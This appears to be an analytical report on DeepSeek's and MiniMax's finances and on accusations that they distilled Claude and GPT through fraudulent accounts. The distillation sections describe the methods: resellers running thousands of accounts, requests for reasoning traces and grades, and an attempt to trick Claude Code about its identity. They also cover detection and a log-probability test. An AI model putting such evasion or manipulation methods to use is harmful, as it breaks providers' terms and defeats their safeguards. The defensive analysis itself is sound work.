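*Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. A margin of 82.9 per cent means DeepSeek spent about 17 cents to serve each dollar of API sales. These sales cover several models at several prices, so V4-Flash's own margin could be lower. PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Revenue Nears $500 Million as Chinese AI Startup Eyes IPO*, also citing The Information, gives a margin of 70 to 80 per cent for V4 and credits improvements that let DeepSeek answer more queries with fewer chips.

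Both figures describe the months before the August increase, so DeepSeek did not need to raise prices to cover the cost of its API. ThePrint's *China’s DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day* reports that in early 2025 the company claimed a "theoretical" profit of 545 per cent of its costs, a gross margin of about 84 per cent. DeepSeek warned at the time that its real revenue was much lower, but the margin reported for 2026 is close to the theoretical one.

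The free chatbot probably explains why the overall margin is so much lower. 张 reports that nearly all of DeepSeek's revenue comes from the API, while the app is free and has no advertising. An 82.9 per cent margin on 475 million yuan of API sales would give a gross profit of about 394 million yuan. The overall margin gives only about 212 million, which leaves roughly 180 million yuan of costs for services that bring in little or no revenue.

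Investors' money therefore pays more for the app and new models than for cheap API access. 钛媒体's *烧钱与营收并进，DeepSeek被曝前七个月收入4.75亿元，Minimax连夜披露ARR暴涨500%* reports that DeepSeek spent 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of the year, 23 times its revenue. The reported loss is much smaller than that spending, probably because companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they use it. Gross margin also excludes research spending, so it cannot show whether DeepSeek saved money on development by copying American models.

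Until June, Liang had paid for all this out of his own fortune, according to The Information. DeepSeek then raised about 50 billion yuan from investors who, Sacra reports, agreed not to sell for five years. In September it was seeking another 50 billion. Sacra cites a Crunchbase report that it raised $15.9 billion in October, about twice what it had sought.

DeepSeek's annualised revenue, which is recent revenue projected over a full year, reached $1 billion in September, up from less than $500 million a few months earlier. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* attributes the growth partly to the price increase. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had raised prices by 2.3 to 4.5 times without losing customers. The revenue figure is consistent with his claim but does not prove that demand grew, since higher prices alone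 could have doubled revenue. DeepSeek's weekly usage on OpenRouter had risen before the increase, from 10.5 trillion tokens in the week of 27 July to 17.3 trillion the week after.

### MiniMax's finances

MiniMax's margin is too thin to support the engineering explanation for the company as a whole. For every $100 of revenue in the first half of 2026, MiniMax spent about $82 on providing its services and another $255 on research and development.

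In the filing, MiniMax says its margin rose to 17.9 per cent from 12.1 per cent a year earlier, and credits more efficient infrastructure. But the margin was higher in the second half of 2025. CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026) gives a margin of 25.4 per cent for the whole of 2025, on revenue of $79.0 million. Subtracting the first half leaves about $48.6 million in revenue and $16.4 million in gross profit for the second half, a margin of about 34 per cent. MiniMax's margin therefore fell by almost half in six months, as its revenue more than doubled.

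Over the same period, MiniMax shifted from selling its own apps to selling access to its models. API and other business services brought in 63 per cent of revenue, up from 30 per cent a year earlier. Low prices for these services could explain the fall, but MiniMax does not publish a margin for them. 钛媒体 reports an API margin of 82.9 per cent for MiniMax, apparently because it confused the company with DeepSeek. At that margin, MiniMax's $73.9 million in business revenue would have produced $61 million in gross profit, nearly three times the gross profit of the whole company.

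The filing covers a period that ended a month before H3 came out, so it cannot show whether MiniMax makes money on a 12-yuan clip. Tian Feng may be right that H3's price reflects lower costs, even though the company is losing a lot of money overall.

Growth alone will not close the gap between MiniMax's gross profit and its research spending. Its annualised revenue passed $800 million in August. At a gross margin of 17.9 per cent, that would produce about $143 million a year in gross profit, while research spending in the first half ran at an annual rate of nearly $600 million. To cover that research from the same revenue, MiniMax would need a gross margin of about 74 per cent. It has also set aside no money for the copyright cases against it, because it says it cannot predict the outcome.

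MiniMax can nevertheless afford low prices for some time. It held $1.32 billion in cash and financial investments at the end of June and raised about $2 billion more in July. Its adjusted loss, which leaves out share-based pay, listing costs and some changes in the value of financial liabilities, was $293 million in the first half. At that rate the money would last more than five years, but the adjusted loss had doubled within a year. MiniMax has continued to compete on price, advertising a 70 per cent reduction in usage costs when it released M3.1 Flash in the autumn.

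### The July fundraising and the share price

MiniMax announced its plan to raise the money on 10 July. It completed the share sale on 14 July and the bond sale on 16 July, according to its *Completion of Placing of 35,600,000 New Class A Shares Under General Mandate*. However, 陈 describes the financing as complete on 10 July, and Caixin's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Raises HK$16 Billion From Equity, Convertible Bond Sale* (2026) reported that day that the company had raised the money.

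The shares raised HK$9.54 billion and the bonds HK$6.5 billion, a total of HK$16.04 billion before fees and about HK$15.88 billion after. Davis Polk's *MiniMax concurrent HK$16.04 billion placement of shares and convertible bonds*, a notice from MiniMax's lawyers, gives the same total before fees. MiniMax planned to spend 80 per cent of the money on infrastructure and model research.

MiniMax's share price was already volatile. It peaked at HK$1,330 in March. On 8 July it rose nearly 12 per cent, and on 9 July, when a six-month ban on sales by early investors expired, it fell 17.98 per cent to HK$297.40. *MiniMax Sinks for Second Day* (Liu Xiaojie, 2026) reports that the price fell another 9.8 per cent on 10 July, after MiniMax announced that it would issue new shares at HK$268.

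MiniMax's shares closed 13.15 per cent higher on 31 July, the day the company launched H3. The launch may have helped, but technology shares rose sharply across Asia that day. According to headlines published alongside 陈's article, South Korea's stock market jumped 13 per cent, enough to trigger a trading halt, and the chipmaker SK Hynix gained more than 27 per cent.

Even after that rise, MiniMax's market value of HK$80.5 billion implies a share price of about HK$231, 14 per cent less than investors had paid in the middle of the month. Bondholders can exchange their bonds for shares at HK$335 each. If the share price stays well below that, they will probably want cash when the bonds fall due in 2027.

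MiniMax's shares fell 8.98 per cent on 10 September, the day DeepSeek cut its prices. Zhipu's fell 10.34 per cent the same day, so investors were probably reacting to the price cut and not to news about MiniMax alone. TMTPost also reports a 22.98 per cent fall for MiniMax, but that covers September up to the 11th, and most of it happened on other days.

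## Whether the models were built by copying American ones

US officials and American AI companies say that DeepSeek and MiniMax have both trained their models on the answers of American ones. They accuse Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to send millions of requests to models such as Claude and GPT, and of training their own models on the replies. The American companies' terms of service forbid this, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. DeepSeek's and MiniMax's financial accounts cannot show whether they saved money on research this way.

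### The published accusations

Anthropic's post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) gives the most detailed account of DeepSeek's and MiniMax's alleged distillation. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Of these, it attributes just over 150,000 to DeepSeek and more than 13 million to MiniMax.

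In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step, producing text for training another model to reason. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked for inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions, such as ones about dissidents. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek did this to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

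MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use. Anthropic noticed the activity while it was still going on, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Linking accounts to a company is difficult because the developers bought access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic says it compared internet addresses, the technical data attached to requests and the infrastructure behind them, and in some cases checked its conclusions with other companies that had seen the same activity. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers. It also matched the timing of MiniMax's requests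 to the company's public product plans.

OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in February. According to Just Security, the company told the House of Representatives' China committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' output.

On 8 September the US government published its own findings in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accused six companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also wrote that MiniMax had tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into believing it was a MiniMax product.

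| | DeepSeek | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | over 150,000 | over 13 million |
| Share of the exchanges by all three companies | about 1% | about 79% |
| Main targets, according to Anthropic | reasoning, grading, avoiding censored topics | coding as an agent, use of tools |
| Period, according to NSA, CISA and FBI | late 2024 to mid-2025 | late 2025 |
| Models improved, according to NSA, CISA and FBI | R1 and V3 | M2 |

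The agencies' dates for DeepSeek conflict with the models' release dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 by mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek had released the first V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, so those two American models could have contributed only to later versions, such as V3.2. In the passages on DeepSeek and MiniMax, the agencies also describe what the companies took without explaining how they know.

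Anthropic's account is more convincing because it explains how Anthropic attributed the requests, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It also supports limits on chip exports to China and cites distillation as another reason for them. Anthropic could see from its logs who sent the requests and what Claude replied, but not what a developer then did with the replies. Some of MiniMax's requests may have been ordinary programming work, since the agencies say its staff used Claude Code to write and review their own software.

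Two days after the government's advisory, Anthropic published another report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), on activity it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Moonshot and other Chinese developers of improperly using user data. According to the headline, Anthropic says the developers passed their Chinese users' data to Claude to get answers for distillation. Of the accusations, this one is the closest in time to the release of V4-Flash-0731.

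### The replies

On 27 July, four days before the releases, China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the threats of sanctions. In Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson said the American moves "lack factual basis and legal justification" and apply a double standard. The spokesperson also said many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models.

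The ministry also argued that leading Chinese and American models now come out too close together for copying to explain Chinese progress. This argument is somewhat persuasive for Kimi K3, which appeared about five weeks after Claude Fable 5 entered the Terminal Bench leaderboard. But a developer can quickly add another model's answers to the last stage of training, and Anthropic says MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

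Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that, after the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers around the world use. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. American officials already accept the technique as legitimate, so this defence doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. The comparison with American companies also omits that DeepSeek's MIT licence lets anyone train on V4-Flash's answers, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit competitors from training on their models' answers.

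Neither DeepSeek nor MiniMax had responded publicly to the February accusation when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* went to press. In September, none of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Neither DeepSeek nor MiniMax has therefore offered an innocent explanation for the accounts that Anthropic describes, though their silence is not an admission.

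Some American companies are wary of the government's campaign. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with taking data without permission. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed it. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that the signatories wanted narrow legal and commercial remedies for unlawful extraction. That week OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, according to Axios.

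### Rivals' answers, in-house teachers and open parts

DeepSeek's V4 report uses "distillation" to mean merging DeepSeek's own specialist models into one, so the passage is not an admission of copying American models. The method would not work with Claude or GPT as the teacher, because it needs the teacher's probabilities for every token in DeepSeek's vocabulary. American APIs return text and, at most, the probabilities of a few likely tokens. The American models also divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities would not line up with DeepSeek's.

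But in-house distillation does not rule out copying at an earlier stage. Each of DeepSeek's specialists first learned from examples of good answers. If Claude had written some of the examples for the coding specialist, that specialist would have picked up some of Claude's habits and passed them on to V4-Flash in the merger, even if V4-Flash itself never trained on Claude's text.

MiniMax openly says that H3 uses Qwen3-VL, a model Alibaba published for others to build on, to interpret text and pictures. The three agencies accuse Alibaba of distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, so H3 might have inherited something from American models through Qwen. But nobody has shown that Qwen3-VL was trained this way, and H3 uses only Qwen3-VL's internal representation of a request.

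MiniMax's own licence for H3 forbids using H3's clips to improve another AI model. Anthropic accuses MiniMax of breaking much the same rule.

### What a model can learn from another model's answers

A model can learn how to approach a task from another model's answers. Suppose a developer records Claude repairing a thousand faulty programs. In each recording, Claude runs the tests, reads the error message, opens the relevant file, makes a small change and runs the tests again. A model trained on these recordings becomes more likely to work in the same order, including on programs it has never seen. The same kind of training can teach it to write out its reasoning, call tools in the right format and check its work before it stops.

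A developer can use Claude's grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, even if it never trains on Claude's answers. This is useful for work that no automatic test can check, such as a legal memo or an essay. DeepSeek says V4 grades such answers itself. If so, DeepSeek did not need Claude to grade them for V4, though Anthropic says DeepSeek had used Claude for such grading before.

Copying Claude's answers would help far less in making V4-Flash cheap to run, because the answers do not reveal how to build systems such as its compressed attention or draft module. An engineer could ask Claude for ideas or code for such systems, but that is using it as an assistant, as programmers everywhere do. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillation makes development faster and less expensive. That is plausible, but distillation does not reduce the cost of serving a request afterwards.

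It also does little for broad factual knowledge, because users will ask about facts that the copied answers do not cover.

The number of exchanges gives some idea of how much DeepSeek and MiniMax could have gained. The agent task used earlier to compare prices took 20 calls to the model. If each call counts as one exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain about 7,500 complete tasks, and MiniMax's 13 million about 650,000. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it reported that training several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 had made them much better at reasoning. MiniMax's exchanges with Claude could therefore have made a large difference to a language model. DeepSeek's could have given a specialist model a useful start, but they look too few to account for most of what its models can do. These exchange counts cover only what Anthropic detected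 on its own service.

### Whether copying explains the July update

The pattern of V4-Flash's gains is consistent with distillation from a stronger agent. The update changed only post-training. The model improved most on long coding tasks, where habits such as testing and checking matter a lot, but its factual accuracy did not improve.

Practice on better tasks would produce the same pattern, and DeepSeek attributes nearly all of V4.1-Flash's improvement six weeks later to such tasks. A model that practises this way can learn good habits without training on an American model's output. The official V4-Pro made a similar jump on DeepSWE two weeks after V4-Flash, so DeepSeek had probably found training material or a procedure that worked for both sizes. The scores do not show whether any such material included a rival's answers.

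The exchanges that Anthropic reported in February do not explain the July gain well. DeepSeek already had those answers when it released V4-Flash Preview in April, and the Preview was weak at the kind of work that improved in July. If distillation was the main cause, DeepSeek must have either collected much more material in the spring and early summer or left the earlier material unused until then. Anthropic's September report covers those months, so DeepSeek may have collected more.

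No published evidence links V4-Flash-0731 to answers from an American model. Anthropic's February post came before any version of V4, and the agencies link DeepSeek's activity to R1 and V3. In April, The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* left open whether V4-Pro had used distillation from American models, and DeepSeek has still not disclosed the training data that could answer the question. The case against the July model rests on what DeepSeek allegedly did for earlier ones, which is a good reason for suspicion but does not show whether, or how much, copying contributed to the improvement.

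Stylistic traces such as the "watermarks" that Bessent mentioned would not prove much either. The web contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT and Claude, and V4-Flash's pretraining data included web pages. A model can pick up a rival's phrasing, or even its name, from public pages even if its developer never opened a false account.

### The case of H3

MiniMax is accused of copying more, but the accusations have less to do with its July release. The agencies say MiniMax used Claude's answers on coding, reasoning and tool use to improve M2, a language model. Claude writes text and does not generate video, so its answers could not have taught H3-Base how a flash of light spreads through a room or how a boom should sound.

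They could also have helped indirectly. MiniMax built special models to write the captions for H3's training clips, and H3-Context-IR uses several models to turn a request into a script. If MiniMax developed any of these from a language model that had learned from Claude, H3 would benefit from better captions and scripts. This is speculation, and it would explain only a small part of H3's design. The methods for compressing video into few tokens, generating picture and sound together and regenerating at 2K would still be MiniMax's work.

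MiniMax could also have trained H3 on clips generated by rival video models, but no published accusation includes this claim. The company says the videos, images and sounds in H3's reference and editing tasks are all real. If that is true, that part of the training used no clips from rival models. The lawsuit by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery is about copying American films and characters, so a victory for the studios would not show that MiniMax copied American AI.

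### What came of the investigations

The joint advisory came seven weeks after Bessent announced an examination of Chinese open-weight models. It recommended that American AI companies watch for suspicious accounts, share information and subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected that a company would sometimes suspect the wrong customer, who would unknowingly get worse answers. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but did not claim that it had directed them.

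By early December there was no public sign that the US government had sanctioned DeepSeek or MiniMax over distillation, or had added either to the Entity List. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the proposal to list DeepSeek, which the administration set aside in June, was based on alleged support for China's military and intelligence services, not on distillation. The Commerce Department's investigation of companies such as Moonshot is about whether they obtained American chips illegally (CTV News, *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*).

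Putting a company on the Entity List might not stop it from distilling models. Z.AI was already on the list, yet the agencies accuse it of distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus on a scale of billions of tokens.

Two congressional committees went further than the agencies. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published the results of a joint investigation they had begun in April. They found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and recommended penalties for those responsible. They also found that American companies help to supply training data for Chinese models. The committees received classified briefings and consulted American AI developers, but the companies they asked for documents were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies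 could explain why they use Chinese models, but had no records of how DeepSeek or MiniMax trained them.

American AI companies' own defences may have had more effect than the government's threats. Kratsios predicted in April that developers who depend on distillation would struggle as detection improved, and some evidence now supports this. The Business Times, citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. This suggests that Z.AI relied to some extent on American models' answers. DeepSeek, however, released V4.1-Flash in September and improved it in October. It either depended less on those answers, already had enough data, or could still get around the defences.

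### Evidence that could settle the matter

An independent examiner would need Anthropic or OpenAI to open the logs of the accounts they attribute to DeepSeek, with dates, payment details and the full replies. DeepSeek would have to open the training data for V4-Flash-0731, including the examples that its specialists learned from. The examiner could then search the training data for text from the logged replies. Many matches would show that DeepSeek used the replies, and repeating the training without them would show how much they had contributed.

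Neither side has offered this, and no court has ordered it. A specialist in intellectual-property compliance told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied the government instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. A lawsuit might have forced the developers to hand over records. The Hollywood studios' case has reached that stage, so MiniMax may have to disclose how it trained Hailuo, but that would reveal little about its language models.

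The published weights make a partial test possible without DeepSeek's help. Anthropic could give an examiner the replies it sent to the suspected accounts in spring 2026, along with replies that the same version of Claude wrote to similar questions but that never left the company. The examiner would measure how probable V4-Flash Preview and V4-Flash-0731 find each set of texts, and calculate:

D = (J₁ − A₁) − (J₀ − A₀)

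J is the average log-probability per token under the July model, and A is the same average under the April model. The subscript 1 marks the replies that Anthropic sent out, and 0 marks the ones it kept. Suppose the average rises from −1.2 to −0.8 for the replies it sent and from −1.2 to −1.1 for the others. Then D is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A clearly positive D over thousands of replies would suggest that the July training included the ones Anthropic sent, because a general improvement in the model should raise both averages about equally.

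DeepSeek could have trained on Claude's replies even if the result were near zero. If only its specialist models had trained on them, the merged model would have learned from its own answers as the specialists corrected them, and might show little trace of Claude's wording. Only the specialists' training records could rule this out.
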